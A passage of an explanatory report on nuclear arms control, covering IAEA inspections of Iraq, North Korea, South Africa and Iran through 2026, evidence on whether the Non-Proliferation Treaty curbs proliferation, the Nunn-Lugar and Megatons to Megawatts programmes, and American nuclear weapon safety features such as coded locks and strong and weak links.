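Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found all the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a large enrichment programme at sites it had never declared, including other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had also planned to take the highly enriched fuel that inspectors were checking and use it in a bomb before anyone noticed. The routine inspections had missed the enrichment programme because governments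 had designed them to check only what a country declared.

In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and found that the composition of the plutonium did not match that of the waste. This indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in several operations over several years and had not declared all of it. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two sites that satellite pictures suggested might hold the waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal and, under a deal with the United States, froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

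The inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration, which is strong evidence that the method can detect one. But detection didn't stop the weapons programme, because other governments found no way to end it with consequences they were willing to accept.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state could choose to sign. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and take environmental samples there. The protocol has produced at least one clear result. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier.

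Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of inspections under the Additional Protocol. The weaker system before it repeatedly missed secret sites, though the weapons programmes behind them all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. The protocol's record is encouraging but rests on few real tests, since a government with something to hide has good reason not to accept it. Inspectors also didn't always find the secret sites first. Iranian exiles exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 that the IAEA hadn't known about.

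The agency can also conclude less about countries that haven't accepted the protocol. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project, the IAEA concluded for 2021 that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. For another 105, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Sixty of those had accepted the protocol but were still under evaluation, and 45 had not brought it into force.

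### South Africa opens its books

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

In South Africa, IAEA inspectors had to show that no weapon or nuclear material remained hidden, which is much harder than checking a declared stock. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, then compared the total with the amount South Africa presented. The figures did not agree at first, but after more work on the plant's waste, the agency found them consistent with the declaration. Inspectors also checked the remains of the bomb programme and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

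South Africa's government wanted the inspectors to succeed and let them go almost anywhere they asked. Even so, the inspectors couldn't account for every kilogram of nuclear material because the old measurements were uncertain. The case is good evidence that inspectors can confirm disarmament when a government cooperates, but a political decision, not inspection, led South Africa to disarm.

### Iran under the 2015 deal

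In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for power reactors, and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. It also took out of service about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily, monitor the production of centrifuge parts and use the powers of the Additional Protocol.

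The Obama administration estimated that under these limits Iran would need a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that inspectors could face delays in entering military sites. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions.

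About a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, started enriching to 60% that April, and removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Iran would need one or two weeks to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The sequence suggests the deal had been holding Iran back. It doesn't show that the deal would have lasted, or what Iran would have done once the limits expired.

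### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in nine days later. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

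The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the bombing began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, although a bomb-maker would probably want to enrich it further. The agency aims to detect a loss of such material within one month, but by mid-November 2026 inspectors had not checked it for 17 months.

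Iran's second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026), the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first referral in 20 years. In its November report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It proposed that inspectors return gradually.

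*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board meeting of 19 November. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The four governments said nothing technical prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said a few days before the meeting that inspectors could not return until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

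The agency can't check the uranium, but that isn't evidence that Iran has diverted it. Much of it may be under rubble, and in October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. Satellites can detect such work, but not whether somebody has moved a few dozen canisters.

Before the strikes, inspectors had given every government a figure for Iran's most dangerous nuclear material, exact to about the nearest kilogram. Anyone judging the strikes has to weigh the loss of that knowledge against the damage to the plants. The strikes could also discourage other states from opening their sites to inspectors, if they conclude that declaring a plant makes it a target. No government has yet left the treaty for that reason.

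### The review conference of 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review how it is working. The latest conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to diplomats quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts and decided not to submit the last one for adoption.

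Iran was one obstacle to progress, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which resisted serious talks about disarmament. The document that members failed to agree on would have been modest. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) says it reaffirmed commitments that members had made in 1995, 2000 and 2010.

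The failure has no direct legal effect. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995, and inspections continue whether or not a conference agrees on a text. The 2015 conference failed over a dispute about the Middle East and the 2022 conference over one about a Ukrainian nuclear power station under Russian occupation, and no state left the treaty afterwards. Repeated failure may still weaken support for the treaty among members who believe that the five nuclear-weapon states have not met their own obligations under it.

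### Does membership stop countries from seeking the bomb?

No country has produced nuclear weapons while a member of the Nonproliferation Treaty and under its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. North Korea comes close to being an exception, because it was still a member in the 1990s, when US intelligence thought it might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

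Countries chose whether to join the treaty, so its record could look impressive even if it had no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want the bomb, and half of those 20 start a weapons programme whether or not they join. The other 80 all join, and so do 10 of the 20. Five of the 90 members then have programmes, or about 6%, compared with five of the 10 non-members, or 50%.

Researchers disagree about how far this explains the real numbers. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that countries choose whether to join. They used each country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in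 each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, and it found a large gap between members and non-members. They calculated that a hidden difference between the two groups would have to be very big to reverse the result. A smaller difference could still explain part of the gap, however, and governments try to hide the most important one, which is whether they want the bomb. There have also been few weapons programmes, and historians disagree about when some of them began, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the results. Because the study measured membership as a whole, it can't separate the effect of inspections from that of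 the treaty's other benefits and pressures.

Another way to judge the treaty is to compare the number of countries with nuclear weapons today with what people expected before it existed. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Of the five that have acquired them since 1963, China tested its first bomb before the treaty opened for signature, and Israel had probably built one by then. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later withdrew.

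Kennedy's warning is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. Officials had based such forecasts largely on which countries would be able to build a bomb, but many countries that could have built one never decided to. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, similarly argues that many later predictions that nuclear weapons would spread in a chain reaction took little account of research into why countries had given up the bomb.

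South Korea's history shows how hard it is to separate the effect of safeguards from that of other pressures. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, under American pressure, while it was secretly working on nuclear weapons. The United States then threatened to reconsider their alliance if South Korea bought a reprocessing plant from France, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. The treaty gave inspectors the right to inspect its nuclear plants, but the fear of losing American protection probably did more to change the government's mind.

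## Paying to secure and destroy weapons: the Nunn-Lugar programme

IAEA inspectors check nuclear material, but they don't guard it or pay to have weapons destroyed. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing and could no longer be relied on to guard its nuclear material or destroy its weapons. The United States therefore paid it to secure and dismantle weapons built to attack American cities.

### The problem in 1991

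In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Gorbachev, and for three days it was unclear who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved into 15 countries, leaving about 30,000 nuclear warheads. Four of the new countries (Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus) had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory. Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025), in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*, put Ukraine's share at more than 4,500 weapons of all ranges, the third-largest arsenal in the world.

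Uranium and plutonium were a separate worry because they are easier to steal than missiles. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister disclosed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, more than US analysts had thought. In a July 1994 cable, since declassified, the US embassy reported that staff at two Russian weapons laboratories had gone unpaid for three months (National Security Archive, 2014). The diplomats wrote that this made thefts more likely, though not certain. Russian officials had disputed the size of the danger, telling the embassy in 1992 that press reports of nuclear smuggling were unreliable.

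### What the money bought

In late 1991, Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme is officially named Cooperative Threat Reduction, but most people call it Nunn-Lugar after Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the senators who proposed it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* quotes Nunn's warning that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or their greatest spread.

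The United States supplied equipment, contractors and money for several kinds of work:

- cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines, and destroying missile silos;
- moving warheads by train to safer depots or to plants that would dismantle them;
- improving security at 24 warhead storage sites, and replacing paper inventories with electronic ones;
- finding civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists.

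The Department of Energy ran a related programme to protect nuclear material, first in the former Soviet Union and later elsewhere. The programme received about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014.

A 1992 agreement with Russia set the legal terms, including protection for the Americans against lawsuits and Russian taxes. The Americans also expected to see the work they had paid for. Defense Daily's *DTRA Completes Elimination of Russian SS-24 ICBMs* reports that officials from both countries watched workers at Perm in Russia cut up the last SS-24, a long-range missile that carried ten warheads.

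### The official tally

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which ran the Pentagon's part of the programme, published a running count. The table gives the main figures from DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which covers work up to 31 May 2013.

| Item | Held around 1994 | Eliminated with US help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads "deactivated" | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
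| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 100% |

The figures for missiles, silos and submarines are good evidence of a physical change, because they are large and Americans could see the wreckage. The figure for warheads is weaker evidence. In a later summary, DTRA says that destroying the missiles deactivated "up to" 7,616 associated warheads. A warhead therefore counts as deactivated once its missile is destroyed, even if the warhead is intact in a Russian depot.

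### Three countries give up their weapons

Russia had moved all the short-range weapons out of Ukraine by May 1992, although Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, suspended the transfers for a time that February. About 1,900 long-range warheads remained, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. Ukraine's parliament had said in 1990 that the country would be non-nuclear, but many of its members now said Ukraine owned the weapons and wanted something in return for giving them up.

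Steven Pifer, who took part in the talks as a US diplomat, recalls that Ukraine wanted to know who would protect it afterwards, who would pay for the uranium in the warheads and for destroying the missiles, and where and how the work would be done. The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine settled these questions in Moscow in January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling and receive reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium. Nunn-Lugar money would pay for destroying missiles, silos and bombers in Ukraine.

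Russia could not easily afford the reactor fuel for Ukraine, so the United States advanced Russia $160 million, which Russia repaid in uranium. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004) calls the fuel compensation "crucial" to Ukraine's agreement, along with the dismantling aid and the promises about security. Timbie was a State Department official and so not a neutral judge, but Ukraine had asked for payment throughout the talks.

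Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1994. The same day, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last train of warheads reached Russia on 1 June 1996, according to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*. The missiles, silos and bombers were gone by 2001, though Ukraine handed some of the missiles and bombers to Russia in return for debt relief.

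Kazakhstan and Belarus resisted less, and by the end of 1996 all their warheads had gone to Russia too. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that this outcome "was not preordained", citing Ukraine's doubts in 1992 and 1993. This is the programme result most likely to have changed the course of events, because three countries that might have kept nuclear weapons gave them up. But aid was only part of the reason, as all three also wanted good relations with the West, which would have been very difficult if they had kept the weapons.

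### The airlift from Kazakhstan

In 1993 the director of a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, offered to sell the United States some highly enriched uranium. It was left over from a Soviet submarine project that had ended in 1981, and Moscow had apparently forgotten about it. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* describes how an American diplomat, Andy Weber, visited the plant and found the uranium behind an old-fashioned padlock. Tests showed it was about 90% uranium-235.

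Kazakhstan's president was willing to let the material go. According to ADST's *Operation Sapphire* (2020), the recollections of a US diplomat who served there, the main obstacle was Washington. A team of 31 Americans started repacking the material on 14 October 1994. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, for four weeks, and moved the contents of 1,032 containers into 448 shipping drums. Bad weather and mechanical faults delayed the cargo planes for several days, and they left for the United States on 20 and 21 November.

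DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* says the cargo contained roughly 600 kg of uranium-235, enough for more than 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure. It also describes the mission's faults, including weak leadership and team members who discussed classified matters within earshot of foreigners. After the mission, the United States offered the uranium for IAEA safeguards while waiting to dilute it. Washington is thought to have paid Kazakhstan tens of millions of dollars, but neither government has confirmed the amount.

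The airlift removed material that a thief could have used, but it is less clear that anyone was about to take it. The Americans found crates of beryllium, a metal used in some warheads, addressed to Tehran but never sent. This suggests that the plant had dealings with Iran, but not that Iran knew about the uranium.

### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

The largest transaction was a purchase rather than aid. In October 1991, Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the United States buy uranium from Soviet warheads and use it as fuel in power stations. In February 1993, the two governments agreed that Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium over 20 years and sell it to a US company, USEC. The deal became known as "Megatons to Megawatts".

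Russian workers cut the metal weapon parts into shavings, burned the shavings to make an oxide, and turned the oxide into a gas. They mixed the gas with uranium that was 1.5% uranium-235. One kilogram of weapons-grade uranium contains about 900 grams of uranium-235. Mixing in 29.5 kg of the 1.5% uranium adds about 440 grams more, which makes 30.5 kg of fuel that is about 4.4% uranium-235. By this calculation, 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium yields about 15,250 tonnes of fuel. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by the former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov, gives an expected total of 15,200 tonnes.

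Russia took the warheads apart without American monitors watching. The weapon parts reached the monitors in sealed containers, and they used gamma rays coming through the container walls to check that the uranium inside was weapons-grade. They measured the uranium again at later stages and put their own seals on the containers of oxide. From 1999, they also had instruments running continuously on the mixing pipes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) says the monitors took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year with portable equipment. Russian monitors could visit American plants in return, to check that the uranium went into fuel. These checks are strong evidence that the material left military use, and once a reactor has burned the fuel, nobody can turn it back into the original bomb material.

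Officials on both sides say the 500 tonnes was equivalent to 20,000 warheads. The figure comes from dividing the total by 25 kg per weapon, not from counting dismantled warheads. Adding it to DTRA's 7,616 could count some warheads twice, because some of the uranium may have come from the warheads DTRA counted.

The last shipment arrived in December 2013. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) gives the cost of USEC's purchases as $8 billion. Russia earned more in total, about $17 billion, at least partly because other Western companies bought the raw uranium that the deal freed for sale. USEC resold the fuel to power companies, which used it to generate nearly 10% of US electricity for about 15 years.

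The deal almost failed over trade rules. American uranium producers had complained about cheap Soviet imports, and by 1992 the US government was demanding a deposit of 116% of the imports' value. Negotiators exempted the enrichment work in the warhead uranium but not the raw uranium, which made up about a third of the total value. For years Russia delivered the fuel without being paid in full. Deliveries then stopped for more than six months before the two governments agreed on a solution in 1999.

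The purchases hurt American producers. By 2004 uranium from Russian weapons filled 45% of the US market for reactor fuel, and the domestic industry had shrunk. The United States was still buying Russian enriched uranium long after Russia invaded Ukraine. Congress banned the imports in 2024, and Russia restricted the exports that November. But *Enriched Uranium Fuels Russia's War Machine. But the U.S. Still Imports It* (Gorchakov, 2025) describes a report that another 100 tonnes reached Baltimore in February 2025.

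### Did the money make a difference?

Critics objected that American aid let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. Others said Russia would have scrapped much of the old equipment anyway, since START I required large cuts. Both objections may be partly true, but the aid could free only the money Russia would otherwise have spent on dismantlement, which limits the harm it could have done. For example, if the United States paid $100 million to dismantle submarines and Russia would otherwise have spent $30 million on the job, the aid freed at most $30 million for other uses. The other $70 million paid for work that would not otherwise have happened.

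Nobody knows what Russia would have spent without American money. In the early 1990s it struggled to pay its weapons scientists, so most of the work America funded probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. By 2012 Russia could afford to do much of this work itself, so the case for American funding was weaker. START I didn't require Russia to install better locks or move warheads to safer depots, so the treaty can't explain those improvements.

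The uranium purchase is more open to the objection because it brought in cash. About $13 billion went to the Russian treasury, and in 1999 the proceeds made up almost 3% of federal revenue. Pavlov and Rybachenkov say that some of the money paid for reactor safety, cleaning up contaminated land and converting arms factories to civilian work. But this spending could still have freed other funds for the armed forces. In exchange, Russia gave up material it could have used in thousands of weapons, although it kept an estimated 700 tonnes. Russian nationalists thought the deal was bad for their country, and in 1999 some members of parliament tried to get Russia to withdraw, complaining that the price was far too low.

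### Ukraine's disarmament after the invasions

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, breaking the promises it had made in Budapest. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had already called disarmament a "big mistake" in 2021, saying there would have been no invasion if Ukraine had kept nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* reports that Bill Clinton, US president at the time of the deal, has also expressed regret for pressing Ukraine to disarm.

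Whether the weapons would have protected Ukraine depends partly on who could fire them. The historian Mariana Budjeryn found that launch orders for the missiles came from Moscow. Kravchuk asked for a device to block a launch, but specialists could not make one, so his veto depended on a general in Ukraine agreeing to consult him. Ukrainian officials told US diplomats at the time that a launch also needed Kravchuk's order. Even if they were right, he could only have stopped a Russian launch, not ordered one himself.

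Ukraine might eventually have gained control of the weapons, since it had physical custody of some warheads and had built many of the missiles. But it lacked much of the industry needed to maintain a nuclear force, and its economy was collapsing. Pifer argues that Ukraine would also have lost Western aid and partnerships if it had kept the weapons. Budjeryn found that in the early 1990s there was little fear in Kyiv of a major Russian attack.

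Zelenskyy may be right that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have been safe from invasion, but it would first have had to survive years of isolation and Russian hostility. The deal should also be judged by its effect on the risk of nuclear war. It prevented a dispute over thousands of warheads between two neighbours on bad terms, and it removed 1,900 warheads that had been aimed at the United States. But the invasion gives other governments a reason to keep their weapons and to doubt any promise that does not commit someone to defend them.

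### Why Russia stopped taking part

By 2012 Russia could pay for much of the work itself, and its officials no longer wanted American contractors inside sensitive military sites. The United States proposed extending the 1992 agreement on almost the same terms. Russia signalled in October 2012 that it would not renew the agreement, which expired in June 2013.

A narrower arrangement allowed some work on civilian nuclear material to continue, but Russia's defence ministry took no part, so American help with destroying missiles and moving warheads ended. In late 2014, after seizing Crimea, Russia also refused further help protecting uranium and plutonium. By then, many in Congress also wanted to stop paying.

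The destroyed missiles cannot be used again, but security can decline once the money and attention stop. Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, warned in The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that the United States would lose its investment unless Russia paid to maintain the protections itself. Since 2014, American officials have had little direct way to check whether it has done so.

Russia accepted American help while it was poor and before its relations with Washington worsened. Congress agreed to offer the money within four months of the coup, before anyone knew how many weapons were at risk or how long Russia would cooperate. If Congress had waited to find out, there would have been less time to remove the weapons and uranium. The uranium purchase outlasted the 1992 agreement by several months, probably because both countries still profited from it.

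In 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk as part of a possible peace deal. The technical work would be familiar, but in 1994 Kazakhstan's government wanted the uranium removed and let the Americans in to collect it, whereas Iran has not yet let inspectors see its uranium.

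## Locks, two-person rules and safety reviews for nuclear weapons

American money helped Russia guard its warheads better, but guards can't prevent a plane crash, a short circuit or a launch by an officer who already has access. Protection against those has to be built into the weapon or the rules for handling it.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when a leader orders its use, and it must never explode otherwise. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* why these requirements conflict. Every switch that blocks an accidental explosion could also fail in a war and leave the weapon a dud. For example, three extra switches that each work 99% of the time would turn about 30 weapons in every 1,000 into duds. The Army objected for this reason in the late 1950s, when engineers at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear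 parts of American weapons, proposed another switch for missile warheads.

Readiness conflicts with safety too. At first, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. This precaution mattered because the United States had five nuclear weapon accidents in 1950 alone. In the late 1950s it introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material already inside. These were quicker to use, but only switches and similar devices now prevented a nuclear explosion in a crash. In 1958, a briefing officer assured President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

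### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each had an explosive force of about four million tonnes of TNT, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes what happened to the two bombs when the aircraft broke up. The breakup pulled out safety pins that a person normally has to remove. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented the explosion. The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

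The switch on the first bomb worked, but a stray 28-volt current could turn many switches of this kind. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, noted that bombers had already flown with the switch in the wrong position because of shorted wires or human error.

In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, scattering radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and plants and spent weeks searching the sea for a missing bomb. Two years later a B-52 crashed on the ice near the Thule air base in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs.

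Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. A weapon's explosives normally have to go off evenly around the nuclear core to squeeze it. A crash tends to set them off at one point, which blows the core apart. Engineers call a weapon "one-point safe" if setting off its explosives at one point won't produce a significant nuclear explosion. But Restricted Data's *final switch goldsboro 1961* (2013), a post on a nuclear history blog, points out that some American designs were not one-point safe.

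### Coded locks and the two-person rule

Around 1960 the United States was deploying more nuclear weapons abroad and preparing to train allied troops to use them. This raised the danger that somebody would seize a weapon or fire one without orders. A Sandia report of October 1961, released by the National Security Archive (2022), recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon while alone.

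The coded lock became known as a permissive action link. It stops a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which higher commanders normally hold. A thief or a disobedient crew with a working bomb might therefore be unable to set it off.

A lock also fails if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that for years the Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

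For a long time, the US Navy did not require a code from outside the submarine to launch its missiles, because a crew cut off from its commanders might never receive one. The order to launch came from outside, but the crew could physically launch without it. In 1994 the Pentagon decided that submarine missiles would also have coded controls by 1997.

Under the two-person rule, two qualified people must be present whenever anyone handles a weapon, and each must be able to tell if the other does something wrong. Bombers later got a separate second arming switch, so that another crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb. If one officer in 1,000 might misuse a weapon, the chance that two randomly paired officers both would is one in a million. The real chance is higher, because one officer might persuade or trick the other.

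Faulty equipment can also defeat the two-person rule. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that one knowledgeable crew member could start a launch by tampering with the shields around its circuits. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

### Weapons that fail safe

Sandia's engineers also wanted weapons to sense whether they were in flight. An environmental sensing device completes a circuit only when it detects, for example, the acceleration of a launch or the air pressure at a certain height. Sandia's staff called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The devices work well for missiles, because few accidents resemble a launch, but less well for bombs, because one that falls out of a broken aircraft may experience much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

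In the late 1960s the engineers tested how weapon parts behaved in fires and crashes. Circuit boards melted, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impacts forced switches closed. Sandia responded with a new design in 1972, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which has three main parts:

- A barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation and keeps out stray electricity.
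- Two switches, called strong links, control the only way through the barrier. One needs a complicated signal that a fault is very unlikely to imitate, and the other needs the motion of a real flight. If an accident destroys a strong link, it should fail in the safe position.
- A weak link inside the barrier is a part the weapon needs in order to explode. In a fire it fails before the barrier or the strong links do, leaving the weapon a dud.

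The weak link eases the conflict between making sure a weapon always works when its use is authorized and making sure it never detonates otherwise, because it disables the weapon only in conditions where nobody would want it to work.

Engineers also developed insensitive explosives to prevent a repeat of Palomares. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel, states that an impact at about 100 miles an hour can set off the older explosive, while setting off the insensitive kind takes at least 1,200. But the insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds of the energy for the same weight.

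Using insensitive explosive in the warheads of the Trident II submarine missile would have meant giving up about a tenth of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or some of each warhead's explosive power. In 1983 officials chose the older explosive to keep the missile's full performance. The panel worried about this choice because the warheads sit around a rocket motor whose fuel can detonate. A loading accident might set off the motor, which could then set off the explosives in the warheads.

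### Proving a one-in-a-million risk

In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. For each weapon, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in each accident. He also required weapons to be one-point safe, meaning that if the explosives detonate at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

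These limits were much stricter than earlier ones. A Pentagon study in the 1950s had assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and suggested a limit of one accidental atomic bomb explosion in 125 years. Under Walske's standard, an arsenal of 10,000 weapons in normal conditions would have at most about a one-in-100,000 chance of an accidental explosion over the weapons' lifetimes.

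Accident records can't show that a weapon meets the standard. Thirty accidents without a nuclear explosion are consistent, at the 95% level, with a risk of up to 9.5% per accident. It would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion to show, at the same level, that the risk is below one in a million.

Engineers test the barriers separately and multiply the results. If each of two strong links would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000, and they fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one in a million. But if one accident in 10,000 is violent enough to break both links at once, the chance of a double failure rises to about one in 9,900, roughly 100 times the one-in-a-million limit. The weak link is supposed to cover such cases, so the safety claim depends on engineers having thought of every kind of accident that could defeat all the protections together.

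Weaver thinks a properly built system can meet the standard in any accident, because its parts fail safely even in conditions nobody foresaw. But the 1990 panel wrote that it was impossible to confirm such numbers for every contingency. It had seen recent three-dimensional computer simulations showing that some warheads had a higher risk of unintended nuclear detonation than experts had believed. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore more useful as a design target than as a measurement of the risk.

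### Fewer accidents, but for what reason?

The Pentagon's published list has 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, and all but one happened by the end of 1968. If accidents had continued at the earlier rate, there would have been about 20 from 1969 to 1980 instead of one.

The exception was at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A repairman dropped a heavy socket down a missile silo, where it punctured a fuel tank. The fuel exploded more than eight hours later and killed one person, but the warhead stayed intact. The accidents also became less severe, as none between 1968 and the panel's report in 1990 scattered plutonium. None of the accidents before or after 1968 caused a nuclear explosion.

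Broader counts are much higher for the early years. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960, including events too minor for the Pentagon's list, so the two counts can't be combined into a trend.

The new designs can't explain the drop after 1968, because the first weapon with strong and weak links entered service only in 1977. Around 1990, just 52% of the stockpile had these links and 25% had insensitive explosives. A better explanation is that the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock, ending those flights the day after the Thule crash in January 1968. The growing role of missiles in silos and submarines probably helped too.

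Safer designs mainly affect what happens once an accident has begun, and there have been too few serious accidents since 1977 to test them. Laboratory tests give good reason to think the designs would help. But the accident record more strongly supports keeping weapons out of the air, which the United States could have done after Goldsboro, seven years before it did.

### The 1990 panel and later lapses

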